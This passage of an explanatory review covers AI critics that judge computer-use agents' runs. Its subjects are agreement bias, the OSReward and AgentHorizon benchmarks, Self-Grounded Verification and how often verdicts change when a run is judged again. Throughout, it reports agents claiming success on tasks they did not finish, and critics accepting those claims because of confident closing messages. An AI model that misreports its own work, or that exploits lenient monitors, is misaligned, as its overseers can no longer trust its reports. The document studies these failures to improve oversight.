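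The other analysis sorts the runs by length and averages the verdicts of three critics (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5). All figures except the step counts are percentages.

| Benchmark | Steps | Runs that succeeded | Success recall | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 1–5 | 57 | 91 | 40 |
| | 6–19 | 36 | 88 | 46 |
| | over 20 | 17 | 64 | 65 |
| OSWorld | 1–10 | 54 | 97 | 41 |
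| | 11–20 | 20 | 97 | 49 |
| | 21–30 | 16 | 89 | 63 |
| | over 30 | 2 | 67 | 89 |

Critics caught more failures in longer runs. That sounds odd until one looks at what a long run usually contained. UI-TARS would open one irrelevant program after another, or delete files, and the damage was plain to see. Runs of more than 30 steps make up 42% of the OSWorld set and nearly all of them failed, so they pull up the overall failure recall on OSWorld. In the shortest runs the two benchmarks are level, at 40% and 41%. (The success recall of 67% in the last row rests on about three successful runs.)

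This fits the results of Lù and colleagues, who found that critics missed many failures on WebArena but caught most failures on the long office tasks of WorkArena++. It doesn't show that length itself makes a task easier to judge. The hardest runs to judge might be long ones in which a capable agent makes one small mistake, but Andrade and colleagues point out that current agents and benchmarks produce too few such runs to test this.

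### Asking in other ways

Andrade and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with most of the techniques developers use to get better answers from a model. The table again gives success recall and failure recall, and its last two rows show the team's own method.

| Version of the critic | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 91 / 44 | 97 / 60 |
| Written reasoning (the standard version) | 90 / 47 | 97 / 63 |
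| Standard, without numbered marks on screenshots | 91 / 44 | 99 / 64 |
| Standard, with two labels instead of three | 90 / 36 | 99 / 61 |
| Task rubric from Pan and colleagues | 83 / 53 | – |
| Thinking mode | 90 / 55 | 95 / 73 |
| Self-Grounded Verification | 84 / 71 | 92 / 81 |
| Self-Grounded Verification, thinking mode | 86 / 70 | 91 / 86 |

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before its verdict, raised failure recall by 3 points. Often the model only used this reasoning to defend its verdict. In one run, the user wanted to know the location of an item whose picture had a Black Friday logo. The agent answered "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)" without opening the listing. The model wrote that the location would be on the product page, and then that the agent had correctly taken it from there, although no screenshot showed that page.

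That answer happened to match the one on file, so the script passed the run and the critic's verdict counts as correct in the table. The human annotators for *OSReward* (Sun et al.) are stricter and count an answer the agent never looked up as a failure, even if it is right. By that rule, the critics are more lenient than the script-based results show.

Numbered boxes around the clickable elements on the screen made little difference. The rubric that Pan and colleagues wrote for web tasks did slightly more, raising failure recall by 6 points and lowering success recall by 7. It includes a warning about missing steps, such as failing to sort a list before reading off the top items. In one run, an agent had to buy the least expensive red blanket but put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices. The critic with the rubric pointed this out and called the agent's closing message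 misleading, but accepted the run because there was a red blanket in the cart. This critic also received only the last screenshot, so the 6-point gain does not isolate the rubric's effect.

Thinking mode helped most among the standard techniques, by 8 points on VisualWebArena and 10 on OSWorld, and barely lowered success recall. It helped Qwen3-235B much less, raising average failure recall from 51% to 53%. But the two OSWorld rows for that model are identical, which may be a copying error. Without thinking, letting Gemini search the web lowered failure recall from 47% to 44%. With thinking, web search raised failure recall by 6 points but lowered success recall by 17. A majority vote over eight answers changed little.

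Andrade and colleagues then wrote 28 templates for the scoring instructions. Depending on the template, the critic picked a label, gave a number from 1 to 10, chose among Roman numerals, or marked statements as true or false. The team also reworded the criteria and shuffled their order. Averaged over the templates, the critic passed 70% of the runs, while the scripts passed 57% of the same runs. The critic hardly ever chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

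When the critic could choose only between success and failure, its failure recall on VisualWebArena dropped from 47% to 36%. A middle label apparently lets the critic mark faults it would not call failures, and because "partial success" counts as a rejection, it correctly rejects some of those runs. Finer scales brought no further gain.

When the critic scored runs from 1 to 10, it put 74% of them in the top band. The team tried to correct for this with Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The curve can't separate a good run from a bad one if both received the same score. Fitting it on 605 labelled runs raised failure recall from 37% to 40%.

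Agreement bias persisted across the 28 templates, but these changed only how the critic reports its verdict. The SEAgent prompt, which reversed the bias in *CUARewardBench*, told critics to look for faults before reaching a verdict. The templates therefore show that agreement bias resists new answer formats, but not that it resists prompting in general.

Two later studies also suggest that the choice of model is not the main factor in how well a critic judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Its critic reached 0.64 on one set of runs, compared with 0.44 for the older WebJudge, and switching older critics to the newer GPT-5.2 improved agreement only modestly. In *VeriCUA* (2026), prompted critics ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed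 with the reference labels 68–70% of the time on average, and adding worked examples to the prompt changed that by about a point at most. Training the 4-billion-parameter model for the job raised its agreement to 74%. Andrade and colleagues, by contrast, saw steady improvement from Flash-Lite to GPT-5. However, agreement rates don't show the direction of the errors, so a lenient critic and a strict one could have the same score.

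### Writing the expectations down first

The team's own remedy, Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), splits the work into two model calls. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. It sees nothing of what the agent did. In the second, it receives the full trajectory together with its own description, and judges the run as before. With $o_1$ for the opening screenshot, $C'$ for the first prompt and $k$ for the description,

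$$k \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, C'), \qquad y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, C, k), \qquad \hat{r} = h(y)$$

The only new ingredient in the verdict is $k$, and the second prompt warns the model that $k$ may contain irrelevant material.

One user asked a shopping agent to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on its packaging. The agent instead put the first search result in its cart. The standard critic wrote that the agent had completed every necessary step, and the version with the rubric also accepted the run.

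With SGV, the model first described how to do the task in seven steps: go to the deodorant category, search for the keyword, filter and sort by price, look through the listings, open a product page if the packaging isn't visible, add the item to the cart and check out. In the second call, it noted that the agent had neither sorted by price nor checked the packaging, and chose "partial success". It still did not mention the missing payment, although its own description ended with checkout.

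The improvement depends on asking for the description and the verdict in separate calls. When one prompt asked for both, failure recall on VisualWebArena was 49%, barely above the standard 47%. Using two calls raised it to 67%, and writing a prompt specifically for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can see the trajectory tends to write a description that matches what the agent did. For example, because the deodorant agent searched and clicked, the model describes searching and clicking as the way to buy a deodorant.

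The quality of the description matters less. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a failure recall of 69% when the weaker Flash-Lite wrote the description and 68% when random noise was mixed into the text. Three descriptions from three different models raised recall to 76%.

SGV raised failure recall for every model in the study. GPT-4.1 mini gained the most, with failure recall rising from 40% to 65% and accuracy from 60% to 74%. GPT-5's failure recall rose from 78% to 87% while its success recall fell by one point, making it the only model to recognise failures slightly better than successes. Even with SGV, Flash-Lite accepted about half of the failures.

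Most models lost more success recall than GPT-5 did. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4.1 mini's success recall fell from 94% to 84%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 90% to 84%. Over the 910 runs, Gemini caught about 116 more failures and lost about 26 more successes. Some of these losses are debatable. One agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes, searched for it, and bought the first result for $6.99. The script passed the run, but the SGV critic rejected it because nothing in the run established that the print was the cheapest or came from the right category. Andrade and colleagues think the script is too permissive in this case, though they do not say how many of the lost successes are like this.

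SGV makes the critic more accurate, not just stricter. With the SEAgent prompt, GLM-4.5V lost slightly more success recall than it gained in failure recall, whereas SGV raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average balanced accuracy from about 75% to 82%. SGV requires one more model call per verdict. Many of the remaining wrong acceptances come from misreading images, which a better description of the task can't fix. In one run, for example, the agent and the critic both miscounted the objects in a picture.

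### Where the bias might come from

Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes of agreement bias, both in how developers train these models, but they tested neither. The first is training on human approval, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Raters may prefer agreeable answers to true ones. The second is pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A model may have learned how careful people shop online but fail to use that knowledge unless the prompt elicits it in the right form.

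The study's results do bear on the pretraining idea. Adding web search to the first step of SGV brought no gain, so the model apparently already had the knowledge it needed. But if the only problem were retrieving that knowledge, asking for the description in the same prompt as the verdict should have helped more than the 2 points it added. The model has to write down what to expect before it is given the agent's trajectory, which suggests that the trajectory itself biases the critic towards acceptance.

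For the idea about human approval, there is now a worked-out mechanism. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why models come to endorse users' false beliefs. Suppose a user states a false belief, $A = 1$ marks answers that endorse it, $A = 0$ marks answers that don't, and $r$ is the reward learned from human ratings. If training pushes only lightly towards high reward, endorsement becomes more common when

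$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 1] > \mathbb{E}[r \mid A = 0]$$

with both averages taken over the answers the model gave before this training. Raters who favour agreement can create that gap. In the critic's prompt, however, no user vouches for the agent's work, and the instructions forbid the critic to presume it correct. To carry the result over, one has to assume that the model treats the agent's actions somewhat like a user's opinion.

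*VaPR* (2025) found that three families of vision-language models, fine-tuned on example answers, answered "yes" too often to yes-or-no questions about images. Further training on preferences between pairs of answers reduced this bias, and some models then leaned towards "no". This agrees with the condition above, since the direction of the change depends on which answers the preference data reward, but it means that preference training does not in itself cause the bias towards "yes". The obvious experiment is to use the same model as a critic before and after training on human approval, and compare the two recalls.

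Agreement bias may just be this habit of saying "yes". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, traced the habit to attention inside LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023. On three tests where about half the correct answers were "yes", the model said "yes" more than 90% of the time. Its last eight layers put much of their attention on the fixed text at the start of the prompt, and shifting that attention to the image and the question made the answers more balanced. The same change had much less effect on other kinds of output.

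Agreement bias also appears when verdicts are given as numbers, labels or Roman numerals, so a preference for one word can't fully explain it. Models don't share such a preference either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found language models with strong leanings in both directions, while every critic that Andrade and colleagues tested leaned towards acceptance. One older result does look like a habit of saying "yes". The GPT-4o critic in AgentRewardBench reported side effects in most runs, whereas a critic biased only towards approval would have reported too few.

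The bias also appears without images. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on faulty programs written by high-school students. The models correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Agreement bias may arise partly because the critic believes the agent's account of its own work, as happened in some of the mistakes in AgentRewardBench. Andrade and colleagues left out the agent's reasoning and the bias remained, so that reasoning is not a necessary cause. But they did not remove all of the agent's words, since the final action can include a message to the user. The critic in the red blanket example quoted one of these messages.

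Such messages can strongly affect some models. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, showed critics 109 short generated videos and asked whether a certain event took place, such as a woman drinking from a mug. Without accompanying text, three open Qwen models accepted 7–19% of the videos in which the event was missing. When a log reported that the video tool had run successfully, they accepted 78–90% of the same videos. GPT-5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose only from 12% to 14%, and the rates of other leading models did not change either. The low rates without text also show that an open model can be fairly strict when the question is simple and all the evidence is visible.

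Andrade and colleagues distinguish agreement bias from self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own output. They argue that critics from other model families, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, also over-approve the Gemini agent's runs. GPT-4.1 mini accepted more of that agent's failures than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

But the format of the prompts weakens the argument. The standard version presents the trajectory as a conversation, with the screenshots as the user's messages and the agent's actions in the fields that normally hold the model's own earlier replies. A critic from any model family might therefore treat those actions as its own. Only the rubric version from Pan and colleagues listed the actions inside a user message. It was a little less lenient, but its instructions and screenshots also differed. An easy test would be to run the standard critic with the actions moved into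 the user's message and nothing else changed.

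## OSReward: which failed runs judges accept, and why

Andrade and colleagues kept the agent's reasoning out of the critic's prompt. Including everything the agent wrote gives the critic more information, but also the agent's own view of how the task went. Sun and colleagues tested critics with the agent's full text in *OSReward*, a benchmark released in July 2026. They had 27 models judge each of its 1,019 attempts at computer tasks.

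### New runs on four platforms

OSReward uses new runs because many from older benchmarks were labelled by unreliable scripts. The team set up web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows environments with everyday applications, real files and, on Android, decoys such as look-alike files. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and their colleagues screened out nearly half. Agents running on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the rest in runs of up to 100 steps. The team threw out runs spoiled by a blocked website or a frozen machine, so the remaining failures were mostly caused by the agents.

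Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 runs after reading every screenshot, thought and action. They agreed unanimously on 75% of the runs, so any two of them agreed on about 83% on average. Two senior reviewers discussed each disputed run and decided its label together. The team then discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

All 27 critics received the same prompt, along with the task instruction, the last five screenshots and a text history of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. The prompt warns that the agent may wrongly claim success in this history and that a listed action may not have worked. Other parts of the prompt favour acceptance. For example, it asks whether the agent "reasonably completed" the task and tells critics not to count detours against the agent. Since a change of prompt could reverse the bias in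 *CUARewardBench*, some of the leniency below may come from this prompt.

### Most critics accept too much

The table shows nine of the critics and, for comparison, a hypothetical one that rejects everything. Each pair gives success recall, then failure recall. The columns on the right cover a subset of 284 hard cases. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Accuracy, all | Recalls, all | Accuracy, hard | Recalls, hard | Balanced accuracy, hard |
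|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 / 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 / 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 / 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 / 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 / 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 / 45.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4 | 86.8 / 87.9 | 58.1 | 43.0 / 64.6 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 96.6 / 79.8 | 57.0 | 86.0 / 44.4 | 65.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 / 87.2 | 59.5 | 47.7 / 64.6 | 56.2 |
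| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 / 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 / 77.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 / 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 / 17.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 / 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 / 1.5 | 50.2 |
| Rejects everything | 56.8 | 0 / 100 | 69.7 | 0 / 100 | 50.0 |

On the full set, 23 of the 27 critics recognised successes better than failures. Across all 27, critics recognised an average of 93% of successes and 77% of failures, calculated from the published results. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate and recognised successes and failures at similar rates. Qwen3-VL-30B wrongly rejected only one success but accepted 311 of the 579 failures. The larger Qwen3-VL-235B still accepted 45% of them.

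Sun and colleagues had a vision-language model sort the wrong verdicts by type, and people then checked its labels. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one for the strongest critics. The benchmark has more failed runs than successful ones, but this explains only a little of the imbalance, since a critic equally accurate on both would make 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection.

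In two-thirds of all the errors, judges accepted an unfinished task. They also wrongly accepted runs in which the agent had acted on the wrong target, or in which something had gone wrong midway that the final screens did not show. They wrongly rejected runs mostly because the agent had taken an unexpected route or a detour, or because the final screen did not confirm the result.

OSReward states that accepting unfinished tasks is every critic's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. This can't be true of GPT-5.2, because its recalls imply about 119 wrong rejections and 45 wrong acceptances, so wrong acceptances of all kinds make up only 27% of its errors. The statement may hold only for the seven critics in the paper's chart of error types.

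### What the accepted failures look like

Many of the accepted failures were false successes. One agent had to run `git status`, which reports the state of a code repository. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made it seem that the work was done. Another agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the figures it used were visibly not zero.

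In a drawing program, an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image, then saved the document without trouble. The successful save made the faulty drawing look finished. An agent looking for a recently popular documentary chose one visibly dated 2017 and offered no evidence that it had become popular since. Checking these runs against the instruction could reveal the errors, but the last screen contains no explicit sign that anything went wrong.

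Li cites a 2026 study by Advani that describes the same problem, with confident closing messages misleading critics.

### The 284 hardest runs

For *OSReward-Hard*, senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, most of them runs on which the three annotators had disagreed. They kept 284 and corrected 18 labels. The team deliberately raised the share of failures, to 198 of the 284.

The best critic, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 69.7% of these cases correctly. A critic that rejected every run would get the same score, because 69.7% of the runs are failures. On balanced accuracy, Opus still scores 69.7%, but the critic that rejects everything scores 50%. Balanced accuracy also changes the ranking. GPT-5.2 ties for fourth place on plain accuracy, but it rejected 60 of the 86 genuine successes, and its balanced accuracy of 53.8% is barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less accurate than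 GPT-5.2 but almost level with Opus on balanced accuracy. A developer would still want to see recall on successes and failures separately, since Sonnet accepted more than half of the hard failures.

These figures are not typical error rates, because the team selected the cases for their difficulty. The hard set accounts for about 86 of Opus's 105 mistakes on the whole benchmark, and Opus was right on about 97% of the other 735 runs. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted about 30% of the failures even outside the hard set. Some of the labels in the hard set are also debatable, since trained annotators initially disagreed about most of these runs.

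Critics did worst on Windows runs and best on mobile ones. They were better at catching planning failures than failures where the agent misread the screen. A bad plan usually shows in the agent's written reasoning, but the critic can detect a misreading only by checking the screenshot.

### Critics that reject too much

Four critics recognised failures better than successes on the full set: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and, by about one point, GPT-5. They are exceptions to the claim that vision-language critics approve too many runs. GPT-5.2 caught 92% of the failures, more than any other critic. Nearly all of the failures it accepted are in the hard set.

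GPT-5.2's strictness also made it miss more than a quarter of the successes. Of the runs it accepted, 88% had succeeded, compared with 86% for Opus, but it found only 321 successes, while Opus found 401. On the hard set, all four strict critics rejected more than half of the successful runs. Their strictness therefore comes more from a higher threshold for acceptance than from a better ability to detect errors.

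GPT-5 was mildly lenient in the tests by Andrade and colleagues, but about equally lenient and strict here. The prompts and the runs both differ, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

### Do critics take the agent's word for it?

Sun and colleagues think critics accept false successes because they follow the agent's account more closely than the screen. They base this on rerunning twelve critics with part of the input missing. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered average accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing a different selection of three to five screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point.

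There are only two possible verdicts, so every changed verdict turned from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $b$ is the share that got worse and $g$ the share that got better, then

$$b + g = 22.7, \qquad b - g = 7.2$$

which gives about 15% for $b$ and 8% for $g$. Critics clearly use the text, and it helps them more often than it hurts. But the 8% that improved could be failures that critics had accepted on the agent's word, or successes that they had wrongly rejected. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the two recalls for this experiment. The link between the text and false successes is therefore an inference, although a plausible one.

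The text is also a critic's only record of the first 95 steps when the critic sees just the last five screenshots of a 100-step run. Even a critic that ignored every claim of success would do worse without the list of actions. The loss was several times larger on the web, where the search terms an agent typed often contain information missing from the last screens.

Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of the verdicts. These figures imply that about 7% of verdicts became wrong and 5% became correct, so the reasoning helped slightly on balance. The test doesn't rule out that the agent's closing message misleads judges, because on some platforms the final answer is itself an action and would have stayed in the input. A more direct test would delete only the claim of completion and report both recalls.

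Other experiments do show models trusting text over better evidence, as some open models did in Xu's video test. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a critic that could query a database after an agent had moved customer records into it. The critic's queries indicated that the move had succeeded, but it rejected the work because the prompt contained an expert's claim that the agent had failed. Relying on other people's claims can thus make a critic too strict as well as too lenient.

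Andrade and colleagues found that critics were lenient even without seeing the agent's reasoning, which counts against this explanation. But the critics still saw some of the agent's messages, so a better test would use runs that contain no claims.

### Failures with no agent to believe

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built such a test in October. Human annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. Swapping the two recordings produces a failure in which someone competently completes the wrong task. In one case, the user asked for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows a person drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as requested. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps. The critic receives screenshots and a log of clicks and typing, but no written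 reasoning or closing message.

The table shows success recall and failure recall, in percent, on 528 harder cases. To choose them, the team ran three open models eight times on each case and kept those where at least a quarter of the 24 verdicts were wrong. In one version of the test, the critic received the whole run in a single prompt, while in the other it worked as a coding agent and selected which screenshots to open.

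| Critic | Whole run in one prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 95.2 / 43.9 | 77.1 / 52.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8 / 61.5 | 75.3 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9 / 47.2 | 67.4 / 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 / 84.7 | 65.6 / 89.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 71.8 / 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 76.7 / 75.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 43.2 / 61.1 |

With the whole run in one prompt, the two Qwen models and GPT-5.4 mini accepted 39–56% of the failures, although no agent had told them that the task was complete. A run that looks coherent from start to finish can therefore be enough to mislead a critic, even without a persuasive account. These failures are unusually neat, though, because the person in the recording correctly completed a slightly different request. Real agents also loop, stall and crash, and critics probably catch those failures more easily.

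GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned strict in this study, although both were slightly lenient on *OSReward*. GPT-5.4 mini went from lenient with a single prompt to slightly strict with tools. All five models that the table shows in both versions rejected more failures with tools, but two small Gemma models not in the table rejected fewer. The version with tools also used different software to manage the critic's input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking more selectively.

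Lù and colleagues also removed parts of the input and, unlike Sun and colleagues, published the full counts. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 98.9% of the runs, so the swapped recordings look as finished as the matched ones. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, the critic accepted 82% of the successes and 66% of the failures. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, it accepted 41% and 43%. Without the text, the critic wrongly accepted fewer runs, but it could no longer tell good runs from bad ones. The same result in *OSReward* would not mean that the text had been misleading the critics.

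### Side effects and quality ratings

In *AgentHorizon*, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a failed run of a project-management task in Trello and Slack. The person in the recording did the requested work, then made an unrequested post to a channel for the whole staff. GPT-5.5 rejected the run. A critic that looks for the requested result and finds it can easily overlook an extra action.

The critics also had to classify each failure they found. With tools, GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly classified 78% of the runs that missed the main goal, but only 24% of those with a harmful side effect. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 76% and 12%. A rejection with the wrong classification counts as a miss, so the critics may have rejected some of the remaining runs too.

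*OSReward* also tests whether critics notice milder faults in runs that succeeded. Annotators rated the 440 successful runs on efficiency and on alignment, meaning whether the agent kept to the request. An agent that briefly archived an email and then restored it would lose half a point for alignment. The critics rated every run they accepted on both measures. The score is the average recall over the rating levels, so a critic that always gives the same rating gets 50%.

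GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% for efficiency and 58.7% for alignment, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.7% and 52.9%. Critics gave the top alignment rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. The alignment scores are uncertain because annotators gave only 59 runs a lower rating.

The GPT-4o critic in AgentRewardBench made the opposite mistake and reported side effects in most runs. Neither result suggests that critics can reliably identify side effects. In the text-only tests of *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the language models detected agents that repeated themselves well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 84–90%, but they scored 27–34% on side effects. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, whereas recognising a side effect requires judging what the user would have allowed.

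### Agreement with scripted checkers

Sun and colleagues also compared critics with the scripted checkers of three older benchmarks. The best critics reached nearly 90% agreement on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and came within about 6 points of that on WebArena. On desktop tasks, even the best disagreed with the scripts about a quarter of the time. Among the eight critics the team examined more closely on OSWorld, 88% of disagreements were runs the critic accepted and the script failed.

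Not all of those are mistakes by the critic. XLANG, the research group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in the benchmark, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and fragile checks. The *OSReward* results with human labels are better evidence of leniency than these comparisons.

On OSWorld runs longer than 16 steps, agreement with the scripts fell from 76% to 57%. Wrong acceptances rose from 20% to 37%, apparently as a share of all runs, not just failed ones. Andrade and colleagues found the reverse, but their critics received every screenshot, and their agent's long runs often failed in obvious ways.

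Sun and colleagues blame the limit of five screenshots, which are too few to confirm that a long task was completed. That is plausible for OSWorld, but when they varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen on their own benchmark, accuracy changed by only two or three points, with no trend. They did not report results separately for long runs.

*VeriCUA*, which has the same first author, did not find the same leniency. In that study, Gemini 3 Flash judged new runs by agents that used the same model, again with scripts as the reference. It recognised 70% of the successes and 85% of the failures on AndroidWorld, and 75% and 72% on OSWorld. In *OSReward*, it recognised 97% of successes and 80% of failures. The agents, the prompt and the source of the labels all differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change removed the leniency.

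*VeriCUA* gives its critic an explicit rule about the agent's closing message. The critic can use the message to decide what to check, but it needs other evidence, such as a screenshot taken after the action, a file or a database record, to conclude that the agent met a requirement. Failure recall rose to 92% on AndroidWorld and 86% on OSWorld, though much of the gain may come from access to the machine's files, which ordinary critics don't have. The critic also left about a fifth of the runs undecided, and the paper counted those as rejections.

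### Newer critics

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (October 2026), a study of whether computer agents can recover from earlier errors, is the most recent test of a critic with a detailed marking scheme. GPT-5.6 Terra graded each run against a list of about 15 to 20 items. It agreed with human graders on 93% of the items for a GPT-5.5 agent and 89% for a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. It passed 19% of the GPT-5.5 agent's runs, while people passed 22%, and 29% of the Claude agent's runs, while people passed 27%.

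Those gaps amount to one run each, since the samples contain only 36 and 49 runs. Pass rates can also match because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Checking 15 specific items is also easier than working out what "done" means, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5.6 Terra would do with the *OSReward* prompt.

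## Asking again: how often verdicts change and whether voting helps

Most of the error rates so far were measured with one verdict per run, so they can't show whether a critic would give the same verdict if asked again.

Verdicts can be inconsistent in several ways. A model may give a different verdict when it gets the same input a second time. A small change to the input, such as one screenshot fewer, may also change it. Two models may disagree about the same run. A single answer can also describe a failure in its reasoning and then give a verdict of success.

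Researchers who study critics of agents have measured everything on this list except self-contradiction. The only evidence of it comes from single cases, such as one in *CUARewardBench* where GLM-4.5V's verdict reversed its own correct finding about a decimal separator. None of the benchmarks discussed so far counts how often this happens, although Wu and colleagues made consistency a goal when training their critic.

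### The same run, judged again

Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, meaning the model always picks the most likely next word. They also gave several of their critics identical input five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes word choice partly random. Between 6% and 9% of verdicts flipped, depending on the critic (61 to 92 of the 1,019 runs), with GPT-5.5 the steadiest. Total accuracy stayed about the same.

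These rates are lower than the 15% of verdicts that GLM-4.5V changed between two runs on *CUARewardBench*. The results don't conflict, because GLM-4.5V is an older model and the benchmark leaves out most easy tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it, at least for models that reason before answering. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of written answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature 0. Two runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.4% of the time on average.

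The closest recent test with video comes from medicine. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) tested whether models could identify signs of autism in 43 home videos of children. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73% accuracy over five runs with identical requests, but its best and worst runs differed by 7 percentage points, or three videos.

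Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its label at least once in three runs on 16–37% of the 43 videos, depending on the set-up. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the others. With two possible labels, any disagreement among three runs is a two-to-one split, so two of the three pairs of runs differ. The chance that two given runs disagree is therefore two-thirds of the published figure, or 11–25%. That is still well above the rates on *OSReward*, although the sample is small.

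Newer models can give more consistent verdicts on text. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcripts of 774 runs in which an agent had skipped part of its assigned material, and classified how honestly the agent had reported this. It judged each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91% of the runs. Based on the published agreement rates, two verdicts on the same run would differ about 3–4% of the time. The model saw no screenshots and answered a narrower question than whether a whole task succeeded.

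### Why accuracy hardly moves

Sun and colleagues also made small changes to the images. They replaced the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, and in another test they removed the red circle that marks each click. Each change flipped 5–7% of verdicts but left accuracy almost unchanged.

Flips in opposite directions offset each other in a critic's overall accuracy. A change that flips 6% of the verdicts on *OSReward* alters 61 of them. If 33 go from right to wrong and 28 from wrong to right, the critic loses five correct verdicts, and its accuracy falls by just under half a percentage point. That drop matters little to a developer comparing two agents on the whole benchmark, but a developer who uses each verdict as a training label gets 61 different labels.

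*ComponentBench* (2026) clearly shows how outcomes can change between runs, though it tested agents rather than critics. An agent running on GPT-5 mini attempted 278 small computer tasks twice and passed 52.5% of them in each run. But 48 tasks had a different outcome the second time. Since the pass rate stayed the same, 24 must have changed from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass.

Changes in individual verdicts are easy to miss in an overall score. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of text models that judge agents' use of software tools, found that one judge's agreement with the reference labels varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, and treats that as an upper limit on the variation between runs. With 3,771 records, 0.6 points is a net change of about 23 verdicts, but hundreds could have flipped in each direction and cancelled out.

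Sun and colleagues compare the 5–7% of verdicts that changed when the images were changed with the 6–9% that changed on resampling, and conclude that the images matter no more than random noise. The comparison is a little unfair because they tested the changed images with greedy decoding, where repeat runs should differ less than when resampling at temperature 0.7. A second greedy run on unchanged input would be a better baseline, and the images might matter more by that comparison.

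A critic that repeats its verdict on identical input can still change it when the input changes. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), text models chose the better of two answers. On a difficult test called JudgeBench, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time when the input stayed the same, but 36.7% of its verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which would also have looked reliable on a repeat run, changed only about 2% of their verdicts after the swap.

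Critics that work with images may be especially sensitive to prompt wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how far scores spread when the prompt was reworded. For Gemini 2.5, the spread was 0.03–0.29 on text tasks and above 1 on every image task. None of the tasks involved agents, but the result fits the large effect of the prompt in *CUARewardBench*.

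### Coin tosses or small doubts everywhere

A flip rate is an average, and very different critics can share it. Let $p$ be the probability that a critic accepts a particular run. Two independent verdicts disagree if one accepts and the other rejects, in either order, so

$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

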